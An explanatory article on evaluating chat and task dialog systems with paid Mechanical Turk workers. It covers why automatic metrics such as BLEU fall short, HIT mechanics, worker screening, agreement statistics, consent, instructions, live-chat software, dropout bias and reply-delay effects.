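# Evaluating Dialog Systems with Paid Crowd Workers on Mechanical Turk

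## What does it mean to evaluate a dialog system with paid crowd workers?

A dialog system is a program that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech. Some find restaurants or book tickets, some answer questions, and some only chat. Developers need to know how well their system works and whether a new version is better than the last. For about fifteen years, many researchers found out by paying strangers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). These crowd workers talked to the system or read its conversations, and gave their opinion.

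When a dialog system performs a task, part of the evaluation doesn't depend on opinion, such as checking whether a caller got the right bus time. Chat has no such test. A researcher might decide that a good system gives appropriate replies, but Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that it is then unclear what "appropriate" means for a particular system and how to measure it.

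### Why researchers could not rely on an automatic score

Computing a score is cheaper than paying people, and machine translation already had a well-known one, BLEU, which dialog researchers borrowed in the first half of the 2010s. BLEU compares a program's output with a reference text that a person wrote. For each length n, it takes the runs of n consecutive words in the output and finds the share Pₙ that also occur in the reference. It then combines the shares:

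BLEU-N = b × exp(β₁ log P₁ + … + β_N log P_N)

The weights β are usually equal, b is a penalty for output that is too short, and N is most often 4. With equal weights this is a geometric mean, so the score is zero if any share is zero, unless the researcher adds a small smoothing constant.

Two good replies to the same remark can have no words in common, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which tend to share words. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something more active, while a model's reply accepts happily and mentions a new film about Turing. Either reply would be acceptable, but the model scores 0 for word overlap because the two replies share no words.

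Liu and colleagues then measured how much this matters in practice. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help channel for Ubuntu, an operating system, and prepared five candidate replies to each. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department scored every reply from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best metric, BLEU-2, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, where 1 means the same order. BLEU-4 came close at 0.34, but only four of its scores were above one in a billion, and the correlation came from the smoothing constant. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the human scores. Metrics based on word embeddings, which represent similar words as nearby vectors, did no better. When Liu and colleagues randomly split the volunteers into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at about 0.95.

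That last figure slightly overstates how well people agree, because it compares the average ratings of two groups of about a dozen volunteers each, and individual volunteers agreed much less. The study also covers only open-ended conversation with one reference reply. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better where a system only has to put a fixed message into words. For chat, though, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain.

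Language models can now read a conversation and rate it, which is a far better method than counting shared words. How well their ratings match human ones seems to depend on the question. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and language-model ratings. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on its prompt. In both cases the researchers needed human judgements to check the automatic ones.

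### Volunteers, experts, real users and the crowd

Before crowdsourcing, laboratories mostly got those judgements from people they invited in. *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, describes how this worked at Cambridge University. Researchers advertised on local mailing lists, booked students and employees into one-hour slots, and gave them scenarios such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant in the city centre. A supervisor stayed throughout, explained the headset and advised people on how to rate consistently. One such trial had 17 users, who took several weeks to recruit, and cost $0.80 a call.

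Experts are another source. They know what to look for, but they are few and do not behave like customers. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues had speech researchers from around the world phone systems that gave out Pittsburgh bus times, and then had real passengers use three of the systems. With the researchers, one system completed 89% of its calls and another completed 75%. The order reversed with the passengers, as the first system completed 65% and the second 72%. Much of the difference came from speech recognition, because the first system misrecognized far more of what passengers said than of what researchers said.

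Real users' experience is what counts, but a laboratory can study them only if it has a service that people already want. The evidence they leave is mostly indirect, such as how long they stayed. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, warn that a model that keeps asking for clarification will have longer conversations but more frustrated users.

In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) used Mechanical Turk, although they accepted that laboratory experiments usually have less noise and better agreement between judges. They chose it because the pool of workers was larger and more varied, which they expected to reduce cultural and geographic bias, and because other groups could repeat the experiment more easily. A repeated experiment may still give different results. Mechanical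 Turk was also cheap. Jurčíček and colleagues paid workers $0.20 a call, with no recruiting effort, and found the ranking of their systems consistent with the Cambridge ranking.

A varied pool of workers may still include few specialists. Serban and colleagues had workers evaluate only the Twitter conversations, not the Ubuntu ones, because judging Ubuntu replies usually takes technical knowledge that few workers had.

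### The life of one HIT

On Mechanical Turk, people or organisations called requesters posted work, and people called workers did it. Amazon called each unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which was a self-contained task with a fixed reward.

As requester, the laboratory wrote the HIT's title, description and keywords, and set the reward in US dollars. It also set how long each worker could spend, how long the HIT would stay available and how many workers could do it, in this case five. Amazon's *HIT attributes* advised allowing enough time for a worker who ran into difficulties, but not so much that the job looked badly paid for its length. Any active worker could take the HIT unless the requester added qualification requirements. A qualification was a label or score assigned to a worker either by Amazon (for location, say) or by a requester (for past work), as Amazon's *Selecting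 eligible workers* explains.

Workers chose tasks from a list that showed each one's title, reward and time limit, and they could often preview the task. Amazon warned that workers would move on if the reward looked too small for the effort. A worker who accepted a HIT received an assignment (one worker's completion of one HIT), and a timer started. The worker could then submit the work or return it unfinished. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, returning it did not hurt the worker's rating.

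Amazon's *Retrieving HIT status* describes a HIT with five assignments. After three workers accept, two assignments remain. Once all five are taken, the HIT's status changes to "Unassignable" and nobody else can accept it. If one worker then returns an assignment, the HIT opens again for a replacement. When all five assignments have been submitted, the status changes to "Reviewable".

The requester then had up to 30 days to approve or reject each submission. Approval released the reward, and the requester could add a bonus for good work. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically after a delay the requester had set in advance. Rejected work was not paid and could hurt the worker's approval rating, which most workers were careful to protect. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* therefore told requesters to reject only when a worker had clearly made no effort,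 and never because the instructions were unclear or the worker had made an honest mistake. A requester who rejected work wrongly could reverse the decision within 30 days of submission.

This rule is hard to apply to dialog evaluation. A requester can check whether a worker named the colour of a car correctly, but the question of which speaker is more interesting has no correct answer, so careless work is much harder to prove.

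The difference between a HIT and an assignment also matters when reading published results. Serban and colleagues describe HITs of 70 to 90 examples, each judged by three or four people, and report 5,363 preferences from 69 HITs. That is about 78 preferences per HIT, roughly what one worker would produce, so the 69 were almost certainly assignments in Amazon's sense, and there were fewer distinct HITs.

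### Live and static evaluation

In a live evaluation, the worker talks with the model and judges it during the conversation or afterwards. For example, a HIT might have the worker chat with the model for ten minutes about free time. The worker says they have just taken up baking, and the model asks what kind of bread they make. Several turns later, the model asks whether the worker has any hobbies, so the worker gives it 2 out of 5 for paying attention.

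In a static evaluation, the worker judges a conversation without taking part in it. A second worker might read the same conversation up to the remark about baking, followed by two possible replies: the question about bread and "That's nice." This worker picks the question about bread but never sees the lapse that annoyed the first worker.

Static evaluation costs less because reading is quicker than conversing. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) hypothesizes that live evaluation, which it calls "interactive", is probably more reliable. The case for live evaluation is clearest where static workers see one reply at a time. Roller and colleagues note that such a test cannot catch a model that repeats itself from turn to turn, which people strongly dislike. It may also favour dull models. When Serban and colleagues showed workers short stretches of conversation, workers preferred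 a simple neural model to the team's new, more elaborate one by 42.5% to 32.3%. Serban and colleagues attributed this to the simple model's generic replies, which are acceptable almost anywhere. They had an interest in this explanation because they built the losing model, but it is plausible, since generic replies become tedious only when a worker sees many of them.

Static evaluation can cover whole conversations as well as single replies. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) includes a method in which workers compare two conversations. These can be earlier conversations between a worker and a model, or self-chats, in which one model writes both sides and people are needed only for the judging.

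### Ratings, win rates and agreement

A Likert rating is a score on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the worker chooses between two models' replies or conversations. Either method can be used in live or static evaluation. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) used both in live evaluation. Fifty undergraduates talked to a model for at least eight turns and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Four graduate students saw replies from two models at every turn and chose one or marked a tie. The winning reply became part of the conversation.

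Researchers usually summarize pairwise comparisons with a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. A win rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether the total includes ties. With longer stretches of conversation, the new model of Serban and colleagues won 47.9% of its comparisons against a system that retrieved existing replies, lost 11.7% and tied the rest. Its win rate is 47.9% if ties count in the total and about 80% if they do not.

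Inter-annotator agreement is how often different workers give the same judgement on the same item. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Beyond kappa* sets out the two quantities behind it: the observed agreement pₒ, and the agreement pₑ to expect if the two people's answers had nothing to do with each other. Then

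κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the invented example below, two workers mark replies as acceptable or not, 100 from a model that rarely fails and 100 from a model that fails half the time.

| | Model that seldom fails | Model that often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both workers mark "acceptable" | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first worker does | 5 | 5 |
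| Only the second worker does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

For the model that seldom fails, each worker marks 95% of replies as acceptable, so by chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of replies. They agree on 90%, slightly less than chance, because they never mark the same reply as bad. Someone who clicked "acceptable" every time without reading would agree with the first worker on 95% of replies, more often than the second worker did.

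However, a low kappa does not prove that the workers were careless, because kappa can be low even when both workers correctly judge nearly all the replies acceptable. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out this criticism. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the distortion becomes evident once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. Workers can easily judge more than 60% of a good model's replies acceptable, so kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often they gave each answer.

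Raters can also disagree on single items and still agree on which system is better. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human ratings of 360 conversations on a three-point scale, using a weighted kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. For coherence, kappa was only 0.51. Yet among the pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently, the judge put 84.3% in the same order as people did. Averaging over many conversations cancels much of the noise in single judgements. This also explains how Liu and colleagues' volunteers could have a median kappa of about 0.55 while their group averages correlated at 0.95. Averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so if most workers prefer longer replies regardless of content, hiring more workers will not remove that preference from the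 average.

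## How are workers recruited, screened and instructed?

Adding workers cannot average out a bias they share, so researchers also have to consider who takes the HIT and what those workers know when they start. Requesters on Mechanical Turk controlled access with qualifications. Many also gave a short test, and all had to write instructions.

### The filters a requester could set

Location was the most basic filter. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) describes it as a common way to exclude people who may lack the language or cultural background for a task, although a worker's country is only a rough guide to either.

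Requesters could also filter workers by their record. The approval rate was the percentage of a worker's submissions that requesters had accepted, and the number of approved HITs measured experience. Amazon awarded a Masters qualification to workers who had done well across many kinds of task. A requester could also create a custom qualification and give each worker a score from 0 to 100.

Asking workers about themselves was less reliable. Huang and colleagues surveyed roughly 150 workers, and 52% said they answer questions about age untruthfully. More than 40% said the same about gender. A requester who wanted older people to test a model therefore could not rely on workers' stated ages.

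Studies differ by a factor of a hundred in how much experience they require of workers. According to *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019), most behavioural researchers required a 95% approval rate and 100 completed HITs, although close to 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100. For judging summaries of articles, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, required a 99% approval rate and more than 1,000 approved HITs. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, required an approval rate over 98%, at least 10,000 approved HITs and a location in the United States or Great Britain, although their workers only had to compare two machine-written sentences, which took about eight seconds.

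A high approval rate is also harder for newcomers to keep. A worker with 100 HITs falls below 99% at the second rejection, while a worker with 10,000 can have 100 rejections and still qualify.

### The work it takes to qualify

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, estimated how much work it takes to meet these thresholds. Few papers report the number of approved HITs they required, so Kummerfeld looked at Amazon's blog, workers' forums and guides for researchers, and concluded that 5,000 or more was common. Workers on Reddit reported taking between a month and a year to reach 5,000, with a median of 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. The paper's abstract calls it full-time work, which would roughly double the hours. The estimate is rough because it comes from a few discussion threads.

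Kummerfeld cites a finding that 80% of the tasks open to new workers paid less than ten cents. Even at ten cents each, a worker would earn only $500 for 5,000 tasks, or about $2.50 an hour. HITs that required a minimum number of approvals paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all HITs. A laboratory could pay a fair wage and still depend on workers who had spent months doing underpaid tasks for other requesters.

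### Do high thresholds improve the data?

Kummerfeld also tested whether the thresholds work, using 15 groups of about 15 workers each, with different approval rates and numbers of approved HITs. In one task, workers had to mark every mention of two people or things in a 244-word text. Fewer than a quarter of those with approval rates below 99% did acceptable work. Above 99%, workers with more approved HITs did better. In the second task, workers judged how positive or negative short texts were. An approval rate above 99% helped again, but moderately experienced workers did worse than both the least and the most experienced.

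These groups are small, so one worker shifts a group's result by nearly seven percentage points. In the marking task, more workers in the better-performing groups opened the HIT and then returned it unfinished, so some of those groups' advantage may come from people dropping out when they expected to do badly. When Kummerfeld repeated the task requiring a 99% approval rate and only 1,000 approved HITs, 60 of 92 workers did acceptable work.

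Requiring workers to have a 95% approval rate seems to achieve almost nothing. In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) gave more than 1,300 workers questionnaires in 2024 that included five questions with obvious answers, such as whether someone with a cancer diagnosis is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of workers got all five right, whether or not the requester had required a 95% approval rate. One likely reason is that nearly all workers had such a rate, as an earlier study found.

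Stricter filters did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 workers who all had approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved HITs, but 62 of them failed a check in which a highlighted instruction told them exactly which answers to select. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues required 10,000 approved HITs and used the same filters throughout, but agreement still varied. Kappa was 0.69 when one model was much weaker than the other, but only 0.27 and 0.38 in two runs with models closer in quality.

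The Masters qualification worked much better. At least 90% of the Masters workers in Shimoni and Axelrod's study answered all five obvious questions correctly. When the same workers answered reworded versions of the questionnaire items, their two sets of answers correlated at about 0.7, compared with 0.11 for workers recruited without any filter. However, workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had stopped awarding the qualification in 2019. Huang and colleagues advise against using it because it excludes everyone who joined later, while Shimoni and Axelrod recommend it for studies that need neither a large sample nor inexperienced participants. The Masters workers in Shimoni and Axelrod's study were 45 years old on average, compared with 33 for unfiltered workers, which may be a problem for dialog evaluation because it often needs people who resemble ordinary users.

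Researchers could also pay for someone else's screening. CloudResearch, a company that recruited through Mechanical Turk, assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022) by Hauser, Moss and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company.

None of these experiments involved conversations. For the tasks they covered, requiring a 99% approval rate was worthwhile, but the case for requiring many thousands of approved HITs is weak. Kummerfeld suggests letting almost anyone do a short version of the task, then inviting back those who do it well.

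### Testing workers on the task itself

An onboarding test is a short exercise that a worker completes before the first real task. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* includes one for workers who were about to chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. The worker reads a scripted conversation about a bad day and, at four points, chooses between two possible replies from the partner, one of them clearly better. For instance, after the worker's character mentions a problem, one reply asks what happened and the other changes the subject to short stories. Workers must get all four choices right to begin the real conversation, and they get one more try if they fail.

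Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing on each try, or about 12% over two tries, so the test stops most random clicking. It is less useful for finding out whether a worker can hold a conversation, and it may teach workers to prefer longer replies. The better reply is the longer one in three of the four pairs, and one of the study's comparisons was between a model and a version of it that gave shorter replies. Researchers can avoid giving this hint by making the bad reply the longer one in half of the pairs.

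A screening unit does a similar job within the real work. *Mephisto* (Urbanek and Ringshia, 2023) describes a free crowdsourcing toolkit from Meta that lets the requester choose each worker's first real task, usually one with an easily checked answer. In a static evaluation, this task might be a pair of conversations in which one speaker repeats the same sentence at every turn. Workers who choose the other speaker receive more tasks. Requesters can hide more control items among the later tasks. This method suits static evaluation better than live evaluation, because a program cannot easily check a worker's opinion of a conversation that has just taken place.

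When a worker fails but doesn't deserve a rejection, requesters can use a soft block. The requester creates a custom qualification, assigns it to the worker and closes the HIT to anyone who has it. The worker's approval rate stays the same, and the requester's other HITs remain open to them unless those HITs exclude the same qualification. In their guide to the dialog research toolkit ParlAI, Urbanek, Dinan and colleagues recommend soft blocks for people who are clearly trying but not quite managing the task. They consider onboarding tests appropriate when about five minutes is enough to tell whether someone can do the work.

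Some tests take much longer. Zhang and colleagues gave workers definitions and examples, had them explain the instructions in their own words, and then compared their judgements of three summaries with the researchers' own. Only 26 of the 200 workers passed. Nineteen of those accepted a trial of ten HITs, which took about an hour, and 12 finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who remained. The others earned only $1 for roughly half an hour's work.

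When Zhang and colleagues removed the workers who had failed the attention check, average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle any number of workers. But the 12 workers who passed both stages matched expert judgements less well than the researchers had hoped. In dialog evaluation, a screening test that includes pairs on which reasonable people differ also selects workers who share the researcher's taste, and their agreement will then look like evidence that the taste is correct. This is a good reason to include only replies that almost anyone would reject.

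### What should workers talk about?

In a live evaluation, the worker writes half of the conversation, so the instructions affect both what the model has to do and how the worker judges it. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* describes several sets of instructions that researchers have used.

One instruction is to "get to know each other", often while playing an assigned persona. In that study's own conversations, the worker received two sentences describing a persona, the opening message was always "Hi!", and each side had six turns. This mostly tests small talk: whether the model asks questions, notices details and stays consistent about itself. A persona gives the worker something to say without revealing anything personal. But workers may care less when a model forgets a detail about their persona, because it isn't about their own life.

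A friendly but evasive model gets lower ratings when the worker and the model are supposed to have a knowledgeable conversation about a topic. The ratings then depend on how much accurate information the model gives and how well it explains it, or at least on how knowledgeable it sounds, since a worker who is new to the subject can easily miss a mistake stated confidently.

Workers who choose their own topic can talk about things that interest them, which is probably closest to how people use a chat program. But two models are then tested on different topics, and one may score lower because its workers happened to choose harder ones. The researcher needs more conversations to even this out. Workers in a hurry may also pick whatever topic takes the least effort, such as the weather.

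Under an adversarial brief, the worker tries to make the model fail, for example by getting it to write something offensive. The exact wording matters here too. Some researchers steered workers towards open questions about sensitive subjects and away from just swearing at the model. The results measure how well the model withstands deliberate attempts to break it, not how often an ordinary user would see an offensive reply, and they depend partly on how inventive the workers are.

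A warm model that is unreliable on facts could easily beat an accurate but dull one when workers are getting to know it, and lose when they want to discuss the Roman Empire. Both results would be correct, but neither would show which model is better in general. Conversation length also limits what the results can show, since six turns each are too few to test a model's long-term memory.

### Do workers know that their partner is a machine?

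ParlAI can connect a worker to a person or to a model, so researchers could choose not to tell workers which one they are talking to. Workers who know they are talking to a program may forgive mistakes that would seem strange from a person, or they may look for such mistakes. If workers don't know, asking them how human their partner sounds is closer to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

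For most evaluations it makes sense to tell workers that they are talking to a program. Users of a chat program usually know what it is, so their opinions are easier to predict from those of workers who also know. Hiding this also means deceiving workers, and the deception may fail on a platform with many experienced participants. Shimoni and Axelrod think it plausible that people who have repeatedly taken part in deceptive experiments behave differently in the next one. Some designs also reveal the program, because a worker who chooses between two replies at every turn is unlikely to believe that a person is writing both. Concealment is easier to justify when the study tests whether people can tell a program from a person. The researcher can then explain the deception afterwards.

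### Consent and warnings

Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, found that HITs for language and speech tasks often had no consent form. They suggest this may be because ethics boards' standards differ, or because the need for a form depends on how the requester will use the data.

A basic consent form is short. The one that Huang and colleagues used for their own survey explained the study's purpose and told workers that taking part was voluntary, that it would take about ten minutes, that some questions might cause discomfort and that they would not benefit directly. April 2023 guidance from the University of Pittsburgh's ethics board adds points specific to crowd work. The researcher should explain when workers will be paid and what would lead to a rejection, such as failing an attention check. If the researcher intends to reject unfinished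 work, the form should tell workers to return the HIT when they want to withdraw. It should also say how many screening questions there are and whether they are paid. The board accepts unpaid screening of up to about five questions.

Researchers should not promise anonymity if they receive workers' Mechanical Turk IDs, because the University of Pittsburgh treats these as identifying information. An ID could lead to a person's Amazon profile, and Huang and colleagues warn that a simple web search could turn up full names and photographs. They recommend removing the IDs before analysing the data. The requester still needs a separate list of the IDs to maintain soft blocks.

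Warnings matter most when the instructions are adversarial or the model is likely to be offensive. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 24% of workers said that offensive content makes them abandon a task, and 20% said that they answer questions about it untruthfully. When asked what they most wanted to see before sensitive questions, 43% chose a general warning and 31% chose a specific one that names the type of content, such as homophobia. Huang and colleagues recommend giving both. A warning may also change the results, since workers who continue after reading it are probably less easily offended than those who leave.

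### Writing instructions that workers can follow

For one week in August 2021, a researcher in Huynh and colleagues' study registered as a new worker and recorded the language and speech HITs listed each day at noon. She found 102 different HITs and could view 56 of them. Fifteen of the 56 (27%) had faulty instructions, though none was completely unclear. Twelve sets of instructions were incomplete, with definitions or examples for only some of the possible answers. Two others seemed clear until she tried the task, and one was vague.

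These were one person's judgements, and a new worker could not view many of the HITs with stricter qualifications, so the 27% may not apply to dialog studies. The type of fault is still informative, because requesters know what they mean by every answer and can easily overlook a missing definition.

Workers want to know the purpose of a task as well as how to do it. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would help with confusing questions, such as subjective ratings, 69% chose the purpose of the question and 50% chose more context. One worker complained that requesters give too few examples, or only very obvious ones.

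Here is an invented instruction with several of these problems:

> Chat with the bot for a while, then rate the quality. We reject bad work.

A better version might be:

> You will chat with a computer program about a hobby, real or invented. We want to learn how well such programs follow a conversation. Write six messages of at least one full sentence each, and please don't try to trick the program. Afterwards, tell us how well it followed what you wrote. Choose "well" if it never ignored or forgot anything important, "partly" if it did so once, and "badly" if it did so more than once. For example, if it answers sensibly but later asks about something you have already told it, choose "partly". Ignore spelling and whether you agree with its opinions. This takes about eight minutes. We will pay everyone who writes six messages and answers the question, whichever answer they choose. You can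 stop early by returning the HIT, which will not affect your approval rate.

The new version of the instructions defines all three answers and includes a case that a worker might hesitate over. It explains the purpose of the study without mentioning which model the researchers hope will win, since workers might favor that model to be helpful. It can still confuse workers, because its author already knows what it means and may not notice what is unclear. Urbanek and colleagues advise requesters to rewrite the instructions if many workers make the same mistake.

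## How is a worker connected to a model for a live conversation?

After a worker accepts the HIT and reads the instructions, software carries messages between the worker's browser and the model. Faults in this software are easy to miss because workers rate whatever reaches them. If replies arrive late or many workers quit early, the scores will reflect those problems as well as the model's quality.

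### Workers as agents

*ParlAI* (Miller, Feng and colleagues, 2017) describes a toolkit that treats every participant in a conversation as an agent. An agent is anything that can send and receive messages, such as a model, a worker or a dataset that the program reads out line by line. Agents interact in a world, the part of the program that sets the rules of the conversation, including who speaks first and when it ends.

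Miller, Li and Weston explain in *Intro to ParlAI* that every agent has two functions. `observe` receives a message and updates the agent's state, and `act` produces the agent's next message. For a model, `observe` adds the message to the conversation so far and `act` computes a reply. For a worker, `observe` displays the message on the chat page and `act` waits for the worker to type a reply.

All messages have the same format, a set of named fields. The main ones are `text` (the words), `id` (the speaker) and `episode_done`, which marks the end of the conversation. Others can hold an image or a list of possible replies, and an agent can leave out any field it doesn't need.

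The world runs the conversation by calling a function named `parley`. In each call, every agent acts once and all the others observe the message. With one worker and one model, a call comes down to four steps:

```
message = worker.act()
model.observe(message)
reply = model.act()
worker.observe(reply)
```

The same steps can also connect two workers for a chat between people, or two models for a self-chat. Miller and colleagues point out that this requires no changes to the agents' code, because workers send and receive the same fields as models. Researchers can therefore use the same chat page for human and model partners, so a difference in their ratings is less likely to come from the page.

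### One conversation from acceptance to submission

Suppose a worker accepts the HIT about a hobby, with the improved instructions above. The chat page opens and connects to the laboratory's server. The program gives the worker the onboarding test if there is one, chooses a model, and creates a world containing the two of them. It then calls `parley` for the first time, and the worker's opening message looks like this:

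```
id: "Worker"
text: "Hi! I've just started growing tomatoes."
episode_done: False
```

The model observes this and replies, "Nice! Are they indoors or outdoors?" In the second call, the worker writes, "They're on my balcony, which gets sun all morning," and the model replies, "How many plants do you have?" In the third, the worker writes, "I have four, but one has yellow leaves," and the model replies, "You may be watering it too much. Is the soil wet?" In the fourth, the worker writes, "Yes, it's soaking wet," and the model replies, "Then let it dry out. Do you grow anything else?"

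In the fifth call, the model asks a question the worker has already answered. The worker writes, "I grow some basil for cooking," and the model replies, "Lovely! Do you have a garden or a balcony?" In the sixth call, the worker complains, "I told you it's a balcony," and the model apologizes, "Sorry, you did say that."

Each side has now had six turns, so the last message has `episode_done` set to True and the world stops calling `parley`. The page shows the question about how well the model followed the conversation. The worker chooses "partly", because the model forgot something important once, and submits the assignment. The laboratory's server keeps all twelve messages, the rating and the model's name, which the worker never saw.

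### How Mephisto organizes the work

ParlAI's crowdsourcing code later grew into Mephisto, the toolkit that Urbanek and Ringshia describe. It divides a study into six kinds of record:

| Mephisto's term | Meaning | Example: a study of chats between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A group of related work | The whole study |
| Task run | One launch of that work | A first batch of 20 conversations |
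| Assignment | One piece of work | One conversation |
| Unit | One person's share of an assignment | One side of the conversation |
| Worker | A person, with their history across all tasks | One of the speakers |
| Agent | One worker paired with one unit | What that speaker did in this conversation |

A chat between two people is one assignment with two units, because two workers have to contribute at the same time. Only one worker takes part in a chat with a model, so it needs only one unit. Workers are recorded separately, so researchers can check whether the person who rated one model has already talked to another.

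In Mephisto, an agent is a record of one worker's contribution, whereas in ParlAI it is a speaker. A Mephisto unit is roughly what Amazon called an assignment. If a paper reports 200 assignments for a study of two-person chats, there may therefore have been 200 conversations or only 100. Mephisto's public code is now archived, so laboratories that still use it have to maintain it themselves.

### Waiting for a second person

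A two-person chat cannot start until both workers are there. The retainer model is one way to shorten the wait. Workers accept a task in advance and receive a small payment for keeping its browser window open while they do other work. When the task is ready, a pop-up message and a sound call them back. Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012) analyse this model mathematically in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*. In earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk, workers started within two or three seconds of the alert, and half a cent a minute ($0.30 an hour) was enough to keep them waiting.

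The researcher has to decide how many workers to keep on standby. Let λ be the rate at which people arrive who need a partner, μ the rate at which the requester can recruit replacements, and ρ = λ/μ. If the pool has c places, the share of arrivals who find it empty is

P(empty) = (ρᶜ/c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρᶜ/c!)

Suppose someone needs a partner every 12 seconds on average, and recruiting a replacement takes six seconds, the figure Bernstein and colleagues give for Mechanical Turk. Then ρ is 0.5. With two places in the pool, 7.7% of people find it empty, and with three, 1.3% do.

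However, 10% to 20% of workers on retainer never responded to the call. With three places, an absent worker is therefore far more common than an empty pool, and a fourth place would barely help. It is better to call another worker if the first does not respond quickly, as Bernstein and colleagues also suggest.

Waits can be much longer in a working service. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes Chorus, in which crowd workers wrote a chat program's replies. When a conversation ended, any places that no worker had taken became 30-minute retainers for later conversations. Workers on retainer promised to respond within 20 seconds, but users waited 72 seconds on average for the first reply. The paper argues that requesters should pay for waiting time even if no task arrives. To do that, they need a record of who waited. In Slurk's *Getting participants from Amazon Mechanical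 Turk*, the chat server gives workers who never found a partner a code to submit, so researchers can distinguish them from those who took part.

### Dropouts and crashes

Workers may also lose their connection or leave halfway through. TurkServer's *Disconnection and Dropout*, a guide for experiments with several participants, recommends a timer so that no one is stuck with an absent partner. A time limit on the whole HIT is simpler, but one slow worker may use up the other's time and leave both unable to submit. The guide's preferred approach is to disconnect the idle worker and either find the other a new partner or send them to the end of the study.

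Workers who drop out of a chat with a model can bias the results, even though they don't inconvenience another worker. Suppose 100 workers start a chat with each of two models, and 5 abandon the lively one while 30 abandon the dull one. Only the more patient workers will then rate the dull model, so its average rating will probably be too high.

Replacing the workers who left does not solve this, because the replacements who finish are again the patient ones. *LEGOEval* (Li, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit that keeps assigning items at random until each has the required number of completed ratings. Each item gets the same number of ratings, but they still come from the patient workers. Researchers should therefore report how many workers started and finished with each model.

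If the laboratory's program crashes, workers may lose their pay. Urbanek and colleagues advise requesters to compensate anyone who can show they were working at the time, by adding a bonus to another task that the worker completed.

### Running many conversations at once

Crashes are more likely when too many people chat at once, particularly if their messages contain images or video. Urbanek and colleagues therefore recommend capping how many people can work on the task at the same time. A separate setting limits how many conversations one worker can have open in different browser tabs. This number is unlimited by default, so researchers need to change it if they want each conversation to have a worker's full attention.

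Memory is another limit. A model with 2.7 billion parameters, such as the larger version of BlenderBot in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, takes up about 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Giving each of twenty conversations its own copy would take 108 gigabytes for the parameters alone. Urbanek and colleagues advise sharing one copy among all conversations, since running out of memory can cause a crash that ParlAI cannot handle. Each conversation still needs its own message history, or the model's replies to one worker might draw on another worker's messages.

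A shared model may have to answer workers one at a time, so replies slow down as more people join. If one model runs at a busy time and another at a quiet time, workers will experience different delays as well as different models.

### How reply delay affects ratings

Delay can change ratings even when the model stays the same. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people from Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, do writing or advice tasks with help from GPT-4o. Each reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were also higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the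 program was thinking.

These differences are small, and people may be less patient in casual chat than when they want help with a task. But a third of a point could determine which of two similar models scores higher. Large models are often slower than small ones, so a large model might seem more thoughtful partly because it takes longer to reply.

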